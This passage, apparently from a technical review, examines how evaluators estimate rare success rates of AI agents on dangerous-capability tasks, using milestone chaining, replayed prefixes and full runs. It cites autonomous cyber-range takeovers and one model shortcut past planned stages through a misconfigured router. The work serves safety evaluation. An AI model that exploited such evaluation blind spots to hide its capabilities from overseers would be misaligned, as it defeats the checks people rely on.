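- Campaigns that end with an empty pool count as zeros in the average. If evaluators repeat a campaign until it produces a positive estimate and report only that one, they will overestimate the success rate.

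These conditions do not require the agent to be consistent, the stages to be independent or the prefixes to resemble one another. The first is the hardest to meet, because evaluators cannot save what the agent has changed outside its own machine.

### Runs that failed later

Most prefixes in a pool come from runs that went on to fail. In the tidy-and-messy example, 948 of the 1,000 runs that pass the first milestone never reach the third. Their prefixes are still valid samples from the entry distribution, because evaluators save each prefix when the run passes the milestone, before the failure happens.

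The restored agent has no tendency to repeat that failure either. If it has a 50% chance of passing the second stage from a given prefix, that chance is the same whatever the original run did next. Only events in the prefix can affect that chance, such as the agent saving a wrong password before reaching the milestone. The estimate should include the effects of these events because they occur in full runs too.

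Leaving out the runs that later failed would bias the pool. Only 52 runs in the example complete both stages, and 50 of them are tidy, so a pool drawn from those 52 alone would give a second-stage rate of about 48% instead of 14%.

Failed runs are most useful when success is rare. In the two-stage task with a success rate of 1 in 400, about five of 100 full runs pass the first milestone. Even if none of those five finishes the task, their prefixes can all be used to start second-stage trials. The other 95 runs supply no prefixes, but they still count as failures in estimating the first stage's success rate.

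Training methods already reuse failed runs in a similar way. Liu and colleagues built a system that resumes failed coding runs from intermediate snapshots. On several benchmarks, it did at least as well as repeated independent attempts while using a fraction of the tokens. The system is designed to find successful runs for a model to learn from, so it uses a verifier, a program that checks the agent's work, to decide how far back to go. Because the restart points are chosen this way, they are not a random sample of the states in which runs reach a milestone, and the share of resumed runs that succeed does not estimate a stage's success rate.

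If evaluators run the same number of trials from every prefix, as in the original form of splitting, they can count the agent's original continuation as one of those trials. They have to do this for every prefix, whether or not the original run passed the next milestone.

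## The case for trusting only full runs

On average, the replay algorithm correctly estimates the chance that the agent passes every milestone in order. That chance is lower than the agent's true success rate if the agent can also finish the task another way. Full runs include those successes because evaluators can judge them by the final result alone.

Højmark and colleagues compared the milestone method with full runs in 2024. They judged that none of the alternatives to full runs they had examined could reliably estimate an agent's success rate on a realistic task, or put an upper bound on it, and they advised against using any of them for critical decisions.

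### The 2024 calibration test

The test needed tasks that agents complete fairly often, so that full runs could give the true success rate. Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, which should favour the milestone method. In the "scavenger hunt", for example, the agent searches through folders of text files, each containing a puzzle that leads to the next file. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four, so the results come from models that are now far behind the frontier.

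Each task had two to eight milestones, and the agent had to submit an intermediate answer at each one. The agent did 100 full runs per task and 100 stage trials per milestone. Trials of later stages started from the agent's own successful prefixes. The full runs used the same prompt as the stage trials, including the instructions on when to submit.

Højmark and colleagues graded the full runs in two ways. The strict grading required the agent to submit the correct value at every milestone, in the right order, while the other required only a correct final answer. The upper limit in the table is the top of the 97.5% interval around the chained estimate.

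| Task | Milestones | Chained estimate | Upper limit | Full runs, every milestone in order | Full runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
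| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under the strict grading, only "agent script" fell outside its interval. When only the final answer counted, seven tasks fell outside theirs, and the chained estimate was too low on all seven. Two of these misses are marginal, because "marathon pace" and "Collatz sequence" exceeded their limits by less than two percentage points and a rate from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. Chance cannot explain the gaps for the scavenger hunt (39% estimated, 79% measured) or "freon volume" (56% estimated, 91% measured).

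Both gradings cover the same runs, so subtracting one count from the other gives the number of runs that reached the right answer without passing every milestone in order. There were 121 such runs across the ten tasks, about a fifth of the 582 successes. The scavenger hunt and "freon volume" had 33 each.

Better starting states would not have recovered them, because these trials already used replayed starts. The true success rate is a sum:

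P(success) = P(success through every milestone in order) + P(success by any other route)

The chained estimate covers only the first term. For the scavenger hunt, the two terms are 46% and 33%, so even a perfect estimate of the first would have left out 33 percentage points.

### How successful runs miss milestones

Højmark and colleagues found several ways in which a successful run can fail to match the planned stages, and their procedure implies one more, the last in this list:

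- The agent works in a different order. One task that Phuong and colleagues designed has the agent sign up for an online service and then install Flask, a tool for building websites, but nothing prevents it from installing Flask first. Crosswords and programs with several bugs have no natural order at all.
- The agent skips a milestone. One stage in the 2024 tasks had twelve possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier stages could still guess the right one.
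- The agent uses a method that nobody foresaw. On one problem, the evaluators expected a speed in kilometres per hour and the model worked in marathons per hour.
- The agent passes the milestone without showing it, for instance by forgetting to submit the answer or using the wrong format.
- The agent recovers from a mistake. A stage trial ended when the agent submitted an answer, so a wrong answer counted as a failure. In a full run, the agent could carry on and correct it.

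Nobody appears to have repeated the calibration test in print with agents from 2025 or 2026, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues still relied on the 2024 result when they discussed this bias in October 2026. The closest later evidence is about recovery and comes from *Imaging-101* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on scientific imaging problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved five of the seven tasks for which it had passed separate tests of both its plan and its code. It also solved three of the 22 for which it had failed both, because the full system could reflect on and repair its work. The published rates imply that it solved 17 of 57 tasks, including 12 for which it had failed at least one separate test. The parallel with milestones is loose, because the planning and coding tests are not successive stages of a single run.

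A clearer case of a skipped stage comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that the agent tries to take over. In its Zero Energy range, the agent was supposed to break into machines at the edge of the network before reaching the protected services inside. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the models reach those services directly. Two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. If AISI had made capturing an outer machine the first milestone, any run that bypassed it would have counted as a first-stage failure, and the chained estimate could have been zero.

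Shortcuts can matter more on long tasks, because adding stages lowers the planned route's success rate but need not affect the shortcut's. Suppose an agent passes each of four stages 10% of the time, so the planned route succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. A shortcut that works once in 500 attempts raises the true rate to about 21 in 10,000, and the chained estimate misses 95% of those successes. The 2024 figure of one missed success in five comes mostly from tasks that the agents often completed, so it is a poor guide to tasks that they almost never complete.

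Evaluators can prevent some of these losses by defining milestones as results, such as control of an account, and accepting any method of reaching them. They could also let every trial run to the end, even after missing a milestone, and count any correct final answer. But when the first stage is hard, most runs miss its milestone, and continuing them all amounts to going back to full runs.

Højmark and colleagues suggest looking for methods that do not need milestones, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which researchers have used to simulate how proteins bind. This method divides the possible states into regions, which runs may visit in any order, and splits or merges simulated runs to keep some in each region. Agent evaluators would still need a useful way to define the regions, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes rare-event work on language models in general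 as still at an early stage.

### What it costs to refuse stage trials

If n full runs all fail, evaluators can rule out a success rate of p at 95% confidence once (1 − p)^n falls below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 full runs with no successes. By the clean-sheet calculation of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, 150 failures at each of two stages would support the same bound. That is a hundredth as many attempts, but the bound holds only if every successful run passes both milestones and the transport assumption is true.

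Whether 30,000 full runs are affordable depends on the model. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI paid about $85 for one range test of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 30,000 runs would cost about $2.55 million, $1.38 million and $36,000.

Chaining also improves precision when some trials succeed. For the earlier task, with its 1 in 400 success rate, running 100 trials at each of the two stages gives about 9.5 times less variance than 100 full runs. This comparison favours chaining, because 95% of the full runs fail in the first stage and don't use the compute allotted to the second. If evaluators stop each full run at its first failure, they can make about 190 full runs with the same number of stage attempts, which reduces chaining's advantage to a factor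 of about five.

Lower variance can be worth some bias. If half of this agent's successes bypassed a milestone, the chained estimate would average 1 in 800 when the true rate was 1 in 400, but 100 full runs would most likely produce no successes, for an estimate of zero. A sceptic can reply that evaluators who see 100 failures at least know how little they have learned. The chained estimate looks precise, and nothing in the stage trials shows that it is too low.

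The objection is weak when a task has only one route. Phuong and colleagues included a task in which the agent downloads Bitcoin software, creates a wallet and generates an address, and it is hard to imagine another order. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes an even stricter case, a puzzle in which the player moves disks one at a time. Every agent follows the same strategy, so the researchers know the correct starting state and answer for each step. They measured success on a random sample of steps and used it to estimate the whole task's success rate and cost before attempting it, but few dangerous tasks are this rigid.

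A weakness of full runs is that the overall success rate does not show where the agent fails. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a security task in which it had to find a piece of information, complete a series of other steps and then use the information. It found the information in only 6 of 15 runs, and it finished the task in 5 of those. The overall rate of 5 in 15 would have been the same if it had usually found the information and then forgotten it.

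In a larger test, Shao and colleagues gave the agent a short hint about which services used which protocol. It completed the task in 94.3% of runs with the hint and 64.4% with an uninformative message of the same length. Evaluators who used the lower rate to argue that the agent was incapable would have missed how easily a user could raise it. The same hint had the opposite effect on how often the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash found the information, so evaluators would have to repeat the diagnosis for each model. Shao and colleagues also note that their checkpoints need not occur in a strict order. They use the checkpoints to locate failures and report the full-run rate alongside.

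### Long tasks that agents now complete

On some long tasks, rare success is no longer a problem. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower".

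Zero Energy followed in December. It has stronger defences and no planted attack path, so AISI had no planned route to divide into stages. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur gives the run counts for the two models that solved it. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the run counts, assuming that the runs are independent.

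| Range | Model | Full runs completed | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

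These runs are long but no longer prohibitively expensive. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Ten or twelve runs are enough to show that a model can do the task, and safety decisions often depend on that. They are too few to distinguish the two versions of Mythos Preview, whose intervals overlap widely.

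Full-run rates also depend on the test conditions. For Zero Energy, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders responded to the attack. On its earlier ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, and it expects a larger budget to raise performance further. Even in a full run, failing to finish within the budget is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. AISI plans to run the next version from starting positions both outside and inside the network. The inside start would work like a stage trial from a prepared state.

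"The Last Ones" would suit a new calibration test. Its 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and current agents complete it often enough to measure the true success rate from full runs. At $85 a run, 100 full runs would cost $8,500. Evaluators could grade the runs by milestones and by final takeover, as in 2024, and count how many successes took an unplanned route. That share might still be very different on a task that no full run has completed.

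## Does an inherited history change the chance of success?

Replayed starts can improve on prepared ones only if an agent's history affects its chance of passing the next stage. If q(h), the chance of passing from prefix h, were the same for every prefix that ends at a given milestone, any one of those prefixes, or an equivalent prepared state, would give the correct factor for the product formula.

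A prefix can affect what follows through three channels:

- **Environment.** Earlier actions leave files, software and running programs behind, which may be progress or damage.
- **Text.** Old mistakes in the transcript may mislead the model or teach it something, even if the environment is in perfect order.
- **Budget.** The agent no longer has the messages, time and money that it has already spent.

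In the server task, the server rented by mistake is part of the environment, the pages of error messages are part of the text, and the 11 remaining messages are the budget. An experimenter can isolate one channel by varying it while holding the other two fixed. This is hard for the environment and the text because the transcript describes the environment, so an agent that loses its transcript no longer knows what it has already done.

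### Starting from another agent's failures

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) compares fresh starts with starts from failed runs. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, had a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Letta kept only the failed runs, then started five other models from the environments and action histories those runs left behind.

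The five models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from fresh starts and 11.2% from the failed runs, a relative fall of 57%. The choice of tasks may explain part of this fall, because the recovery set contains only tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed, which are probably harder than average. The two figures are fully comparable only if the fresh-start average covers the same tasks.

The ranking of the models also changed. Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first from fresh starts, with 34.8%, but third from failed runs. GPT-5 ranked first from failed runs, though it scored only 20.2% from fresh starts. The five models averaged 11.2% from failed runs, so GPT-5, as the best of them, must have kept at least 55% of its fresh-start rate, compared with 43% for the group as a whole. *Recovery-Bench*, the conference version of the work, treats resilience to a polluted context as distinct from success in clean settings.

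This complicates the claim that starting models from the same prepared state makes comparisons between them fair. The model that does better from a tidy state may do worse from a messy one, and most of a long run may take place in messy states.

Letta also separated two of the channels, the environment and the text describing the earlier run. When a new agent inherited only the environment, it performed well below an agent with a fresh start, which points to damage in the environment. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered performance further, and adding the full list lowered it most. The text therefore also hurt performance, even though it could have helped the agent find out what had gone wrong.

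KC and Budathoki's coding agents, by contrast, solved more interrupted tasks when they received the record of the earlier work. One possible reason is that their record described unfinished work, whereas every record in Letta's test described a failure. A prefix that ends at a milestone falls between the two, because it records both mistakes and progress. It also comes from the agent itself, not a weaker model. Neither study therefore shows how large the effect would be in stage trials.

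### Errors in the transcript

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the text channel with a task that has almost no environment. They gave a model a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

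An answer counted as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy could therefore fall only if the model did the next addition less reliably, not because it carried forward an earlier mistake.

In the experiment, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the beginning even with an error-free history, so a long transcript does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and larger models were no more resistant to the errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier errors lead to more errors because models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them. Recent "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by the earlier mistakes.

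Later work found that reasoning reduces the problem but does not always remove it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on up to eight kinds of task. They put one or two wrong solutions to a question in the prompt, told the model to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The wrong solutions came from the three open models that did best on the task, and the researchers used only questions that those models solved some of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the tested models on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 answers per problem.

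| Model | No earlier attempt shown | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost two to six percentage points here, while GPT-OSS-20B lost more than half of its correct answers. The small losses are uncertain because there were only 13 problems. On another competition, GPT-5 scored about one point higher with a wrong attempt in the prompt than without one.

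The losses were still large when the models were told that the attempt was wrong. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They compared the structure of the models' expressions and found that solutions written after a wrong attempt resembled that attempt more closely than fresh solutions did. The models were still partly following the attempt's reasoning, even though they had been told it was wrong.

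They also looked separately at the answers in which the model itself had correctly rejected the attempt. On these, the Nemotron models roughly matched or exceeded their fresh-start accuracy, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its own. This selection favours better answers, so the GPT-OSS-20B result is more informative than the Nemotron result.

A wrong attempt makes the prompt both longer and less reliable. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) separates these effects for small programming models. Seeing their own failed program lowered the models' scores by 6.1 percentage points, while seeing a similar amount of code from other, solved tasks did not lower them. The harm from a failed program largely disappeared in the largest model tested (7 billion parameters). Error-free text can also do harm. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that reasoning models given a long additional input reasoned more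 briefly and checked their work less often. Telling them to check everything again recovered part of the lost accuracy.

These results suggest that evaluators could add mistakes to a tidy prepared transcript instead of replaying a real run, but they would have to guess how many mistakes to add and of what kind, and the pass rate depends on both. According to Dokme and colleagues, most benchmarks of error recovery inject errors, and only a few start from agents' own. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), the experimenters picked wrong multiple-choice options at random and presented them as the model's earlier answers, and all the models became more likely to go wrong as the number of such turns grew.

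### When history helps

Removing mistakes from a transcript keeps the agent from copying them, but it also removes what the agent could learn from them. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes this dilemma for agents built on small models, which often repeat a command they have just seen fail. Deleting the failed command also deletes the error message that explains the failure.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) found signs that agents learn within a run. It compares pairs of errors that the same agent recovered from. The later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4% of pairs with the same type of error, compared with 63.5% of all pairs. There was little evidence that recovering from one type of error helped with another. Agents that recovered completely also finished more tasks, while those that recovered only partly did about as well as those that did not recover. These are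 correlations, and agents may recover more often on easier tasks. Still, they fit the earlier worry that a tidy prepared transcript leaves out useful lessons.

How evaluators present finished work may matter as much as the work itself. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the *SPROUT* team) tested four DeepSeek models on 250 pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem in 36.2% of cases when the prompt contained nothing about the first, 57.2% when it included an answer to the first, and 58.3% when it also included the reasoning.

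The second problem could be solved without the answer to the first. The prompts also gave different instructions, which may explain much of the 21-point gap. The main lesson for stage trials is that two reasonable ways of introducing the same stage can produce very different pass rates. A replayed start avoids the need to choose an introduction because the agent's own transcript serves as one.

The same experiments can't reliably measure the gap between testing stages separately and testing them together, because the two tests used different scoring and token budgets. One of the DeepSeek models, R1-14B, solved both problems in a single attempt only 2.0% of the time, while the staged procedure solved the second problem for 60.4% of pairs in one configuration, but most of this gap could come from those differences. The staged procedure counted a pair as solved if any of up to four continuations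 answered the second problem correctly, whether or not the first answer was right. It also allowed 10,240 tokens for each problem, whereas the single attempt had to fit both into that limit.

The paper's theoretical analysis adds a more general reason why history can still matter after a milestone. A check on an intermediate answer does not verify the reasoning kept with it. Repeating a step until a result passes makes a pass more likely, but doesn't increase the proportion of passes that are sound. Similarly, an agent may pass a login milestone on the wrong one of its two servers, and the fault will appear only when it tries to install a language model there.

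### Replaying an agent's own successes and failures

Most of the experiments so far used another model's mistakes or invented ones. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Prefix Sampling, a training method for coding and mathematics that replays a model's own attempts. The model makes eight attempts at each task and learns most when about half of them pass. If only one or two pass, the method restores the beginning of a successful attempt and has the model continue from there, which raises the pass rate. If six or seven pass, it restores the beginning of a failed attempt, which lowers the rate. A longer prefix changes the pass rate more, so the method adjusts the length until the rate is close to 50%.

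In the coding tasks, Zhu and colleagues rebuild the state by executing the saved actions again, so the environment and the text change together. The mathematics problems have no environment, so the prefix is only the model's earlier reasoning. Prefix Sampling sped up training on these problems too, which suggests that text alone can change the pass rate.

A short calculation shows why this method depends on history making a difference. Let m be the agent's success rate from a fresh start. Cut every run at the same step, and let q(h) now be the chance of finishing the task from prefix h with the budget that remains. The average of q(h) over all runs is exactly m, so a randomly chosen prefix gives the agent no head start. But successful runs contain more than their share of prefixes with a high q(h), and failed runs contain more than their share with a low one. If V is the variance of q(h),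 the average chance of success on continuing is

- m + V/m from the prefixes of successful runs
- m − V/(1 − m) from the prefixes of failed runs

If history made no difference at that step, V would be zero and both averages would equal m. A longer prefix determines more of the outcome, so V tends to grow with prefix length. This matches the training method, where longer prefixes have a stronger effect.

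Evaluators could use the same calculation to test whether history matters at a milestone. They would take some runs that passed the next stage and some that failed it, restore each to the milestone, let it continue again, and compare the two groups' pass rates. The expected difference is V/(m(1 − m)), where m is now the stage's pass rate. For the earlier mix of tidy and messy arrivals, runs that had passed would pass again about 37% of the time, and runs that had failed would pass about 10% of the time.

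The training results do not cleanly test this, because the method selects tasks by their observed pass counts. A task with a true success rate of 30% will show exactly one pass in eight attempts about a fifth of the time. In eight new attempts from the beginning, its pass rate would then rise, on average, from one in eight to 30% without any replay. A proper test would compare replayed attempts with new attempts from the beginning on the same tasks.

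The formula also implies that prefixes from failed runs should, on average, be worse than fresh starts. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found the opposite. They used 83 failed attempts at tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate desktop software, all by the model EvoCUA-32B. A second model marked the step at which each attempt first went wrong. The researchers then made five continuations from each of four points:

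- the initial state
- the step just before the error
- a random earlier step
- a step that a model chose as the best place to resume

Success@K, measured for K from one to five, is the share of cases in which at least one of K continuations completed the task. All three later starting points did better than the initial state. Their advantage shrank as K increased, because repeated restarts also gave the agent more chances to succeed.

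The difference probably comes from where the runs were cut. The experiment went back to a point before the first detected error in each failed run, which kept the useful progress and discarded the damage. Stage trials would not have this advantage, because evaluators cut a run when it reaches a milestone and keep any damage that came before. The experiment also restored the environment and the agent's history together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

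Another experiment by Bang and colleagues suggests that damage to the environment often lasts. They deliberately drove agents off course, using only runs they could replay consistently, and checked whether the agents returned to the earlier state without being told to. Within two steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18%, and EvoCUA-32B in less than 1%. Explicit instructions to restore the earlier state helped Claude and GPT-5.4 considerably. An agent can sometimes complete its task without undoing the damage, so these figures do not measure task failure.

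### Budget already spent

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a depleted budget. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) comes close to a replayed start in other respects. Agents based on models including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 resumed desktop tasks from states in their own failed runs, with the recorded history but no warning that anything was wrong. Each agent could then take up to 100 additional steps. This new allowance made a lack of time less likely to obscure the effects of the inherited environment and text. A stage trial that gave every agent a new allowance would omit the partly used budget that agents have at that point in a full run.

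The budget is the easiest channel to test separately. Evaluators can restore one prefix several times with the same files and transcript and change only the number of messages left. They may also be able to estimate the effect of a smaller budget without running separate trials. Suppose 30 of 100 trials pass with 40 messages each, and 12 of those pass within the first 11 messages. The pass rate with 11 messages would then be about 12%. This estimate works only if the agent does not know how many messages it has left, since an agent that knows it is running out may skip checks or try something riskier.

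If the agent does not know its limit, a larger budget can only help, so a prepared start with the full allowance will, if anything, overestimate success. To separate the effect of the text from that of the environment, evaluators could restore the same environment twice, once with the agent's own transcript and once with a short, accurate account of the same facts. The difference in pass rates would measure how the transcript's presentation of those facts affects success. It would not measure the effect of any fact that the agent knew but the evaluators did not think to include.

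All of this work examines how success changes with the starting point, but none of it estimates the success rate of full runs that almost always fail. For example, evaluators might use prepared starts for the last three stages of a four-stage task. If real histories reduced each of those three pass rates by 57%, the average fall in Letta's test, the chained estimate would be about 13 times too high. If they reduced each rate by only 7%, as one wrong attempt did for GPT-5 in the table above, it would be about 1.2 times too high. If the agent instead learned enough along the way to raise each rate by half, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 3.4.

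## Which recorded runs supply the prefixes

If an agent's chance of success at a stage, q(h), depends on its history h, the measured success rate depends on which histories the evaluators restore. Stage trials estimate the average of q(h) over the prefix pool, but the product formula requires the average over the entry distribution. The gap between these averages is selection bias, which arises when evaluators collect prefixes in a way that favours those with an unusually high or low q(h).

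### Selecting runs by how they ended

In the earlier tidy-and-messy example, tidy runs pass the next stage 50% of the time and messy ones 5%. Of the 1,000 runs that reach the first milestone, 140 pass the next stage and 860 fail. Evaluators could restore prefixes from the passing runs, the failing runs, or all 1,000.

| Prefix pool | Tidy | Messy | Calculation | Stage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
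| All arrivals | 200 | 800 | (200 × 0.5 + 800 × 0.05) / 1,000 | 0.14 |
| Runs that later passed | 100 | 40 | (100 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.05) / 140 | 0.37 |
| Runs that later failed | 100 | 760 | (100 × 0.5 + 760 × 0.05) / 860 | 0.10 |

Using prefixes only from failed runs underestimates the pass rate, which is dangerous when arguing that an agent is unable to do something. The error is modest here, but it can hide the ability completely. If one in 100 runs that reach the stage is certain to pass it and the others cannot, the true pass rate is 1%, but prefixes from the failed runs give an estimate of 0% and prefixes from the successful runs give 100%.

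Evaluators can still restore successful runs more often than their share of arrivals if they know what share each group makes up. They measure the two groups separately and weight the results by those shares: 0.14 × 0.371 + 0.86 × 0.102 = 0.14.

Choosing successful runs has a large effect on very hard problems. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) took problems that a language model almost never solved in 512 attempts and sampled the model until it produced one correct solution to each. They then had the model continue from prefixes of these solutions. On five example problems, accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix contained a key step, such as a useful lemma, and then jumped.

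The purpose was training, where an easier starting point helps. In a stage trial, such a prefix could give the agent an idea that it usually hasn't had when it reaches the milestone on its own. This isn't a problem if the agent can't reach the milestone without the key step.

### Where to cut each run

Evaluators should cut each run when it first reaches the milestone, because cutting later can lower the measured pass rate. For example, say 140 of 1,000 runs will pass the next stage. If evaluators cut ten messages later, and 50 of the tidy runs have already passed by then while none have failed, only 90 of the remaining 950 will pass. The measured rate falls from 14% to about 9.5%. Evaluators could correct this by counting the 50 early finishers as passes.

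Cutting every run after the same number of steps causes a similar problem. Ganz and colleagues, who switched models partway through coding tasks, note that easy tasks tend to finish early, leaving a harder mix of tasks at later steps, so they set the switch points separately for easy, medium and hard tasks.

Their results still show how much the choice of tasks matters. Claude Haiku 4.5, working alone, solved 60.7% of the tasks in the comparison where Haiku started and Claude Opus 4.7 took over, but only 54.6% of the tasks in the comparison where Opus started and Haiku took over. Neither figure involves a takeover, so the difference comes from which tasks were still unfinished at the switch points.

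KC and Budathoki cut runs at three events in the agent's log: the first edit to the source code, the first test result after an edit, and the first edit after a failed test. These rules do not use the official solution. The researchers ran trials from every cut point they found instead of picking promising or failed states. Their 75 tasks produced 181 cut points, but only 31 tasks had an edit after a failed test.

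At 61 of the 181 points, the files already solved the task. Agents that took over with only the files solved 34–46% of all cases, depending on the model, but only 14–24% of the 110 cases classed as needing completion. A single average therefore mixed finishing a task with leaving finished work intact. Cutting each run where it first passes a milestone avoids most of this mixing. If one command passes two milestones, evaluators should keep the run and count it as a pass at the next stage.

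The point where a run is cut must not depend on what happens later in the run. Bang and colleagues restarted runs just before the agent's first serious error. Evaluators cannot use this method to estimate a stage rate, because they need the rest of the run to find the error.

### Short runs, trimmed transcripts and stress tests

Short, clean runs take little space to store and are easy to restore. They also tend to leave the agent with more messages to use, so the pass rate of trials started from them applies only to cases where the agent reaches the stage quickly. Evaluators can use that pass rate to find faults in a stage or to compare models under good conditions.

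Technical limits can also affect which runs are available. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, kept each one up to a randomly chosen user message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release. They sampled uniformly among eligible messages, but their system could not process conversations with attached files. They also excluded business and API traffic, and they acknowledge that their estimates best represent the traffic that remained. In agent evaluations, runs that don't replay reliably are the most likely to drop out, and these may also be the runs in which the agent approached the task in an unusual way.

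Trimming a transcript leaves the choice of runs unchanged but alters the agent's chance of success from each one. In KC and Budathoki's experiments, the median opening prompt was about 87,000 characters with a full record and about 10,000 with notes. The coding model Devstral solved 49.2% of the interrupted tasks with the full record and 44–45% with notes. Ganz and colleagues found that stronger models did better without a weaker model's transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 67.5% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna's full transcript, 68.8% with a summary and 79.7% with neither.

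If the agent's program summarises old messages during full runs, evaluators should restore the summary the agent had at the time. A trial with a better summary shows what the agent could do if a user supplied one.

Deliberately messy prefixes make useful stress tests. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 open-weight models with reasoning about a different question. On mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight ordinary attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest ordinary score on the mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, whereas Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

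Stress tests can thus expose a weakness that ordinary scores miss, but they do not show how often full runs reach such states. Williams and colleagues compared their uniform sample with a set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. They looked at types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold between models. Where both methods were available, the uniform sample predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour.

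### Borrowed prefixes and importance weights

If the tested agent has few arrivals of its own, evaluators may borrow prefixes from an older model, a human or a run that received hints. In principle, they can correct for the different source with importance weights, which count a prefix more heavily if the tested agent is more likely to produce it than the source was. The weight of a prefix h is a product over all its tokens that the source wrote:

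w(h) = product over t of P_agent(token t | all earlier text) / P_source(token t | all earlier text)

The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel in the weights if both agents face the same environment. To estimate the stage rate, evaluators divide the total weight of passing trials by the total weight of all trials. The source must be able to produce every kind of prefix that the tested agent produces, because weighting can't add states that the source never reaches, such as messy ones.

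The weights become unusable over long texts because small differences at each token multiply. The ratio at each token averages 1 under the source. If its variance is only 0.01 at every token, the average squared weight of a 1,000-token prefix is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Evaluators then need roughly 21,000 borrowed prefixes to get as much information as one prefix from the agent itself. Most of the weights are close to zero, and a few very large ones determine the estimate.

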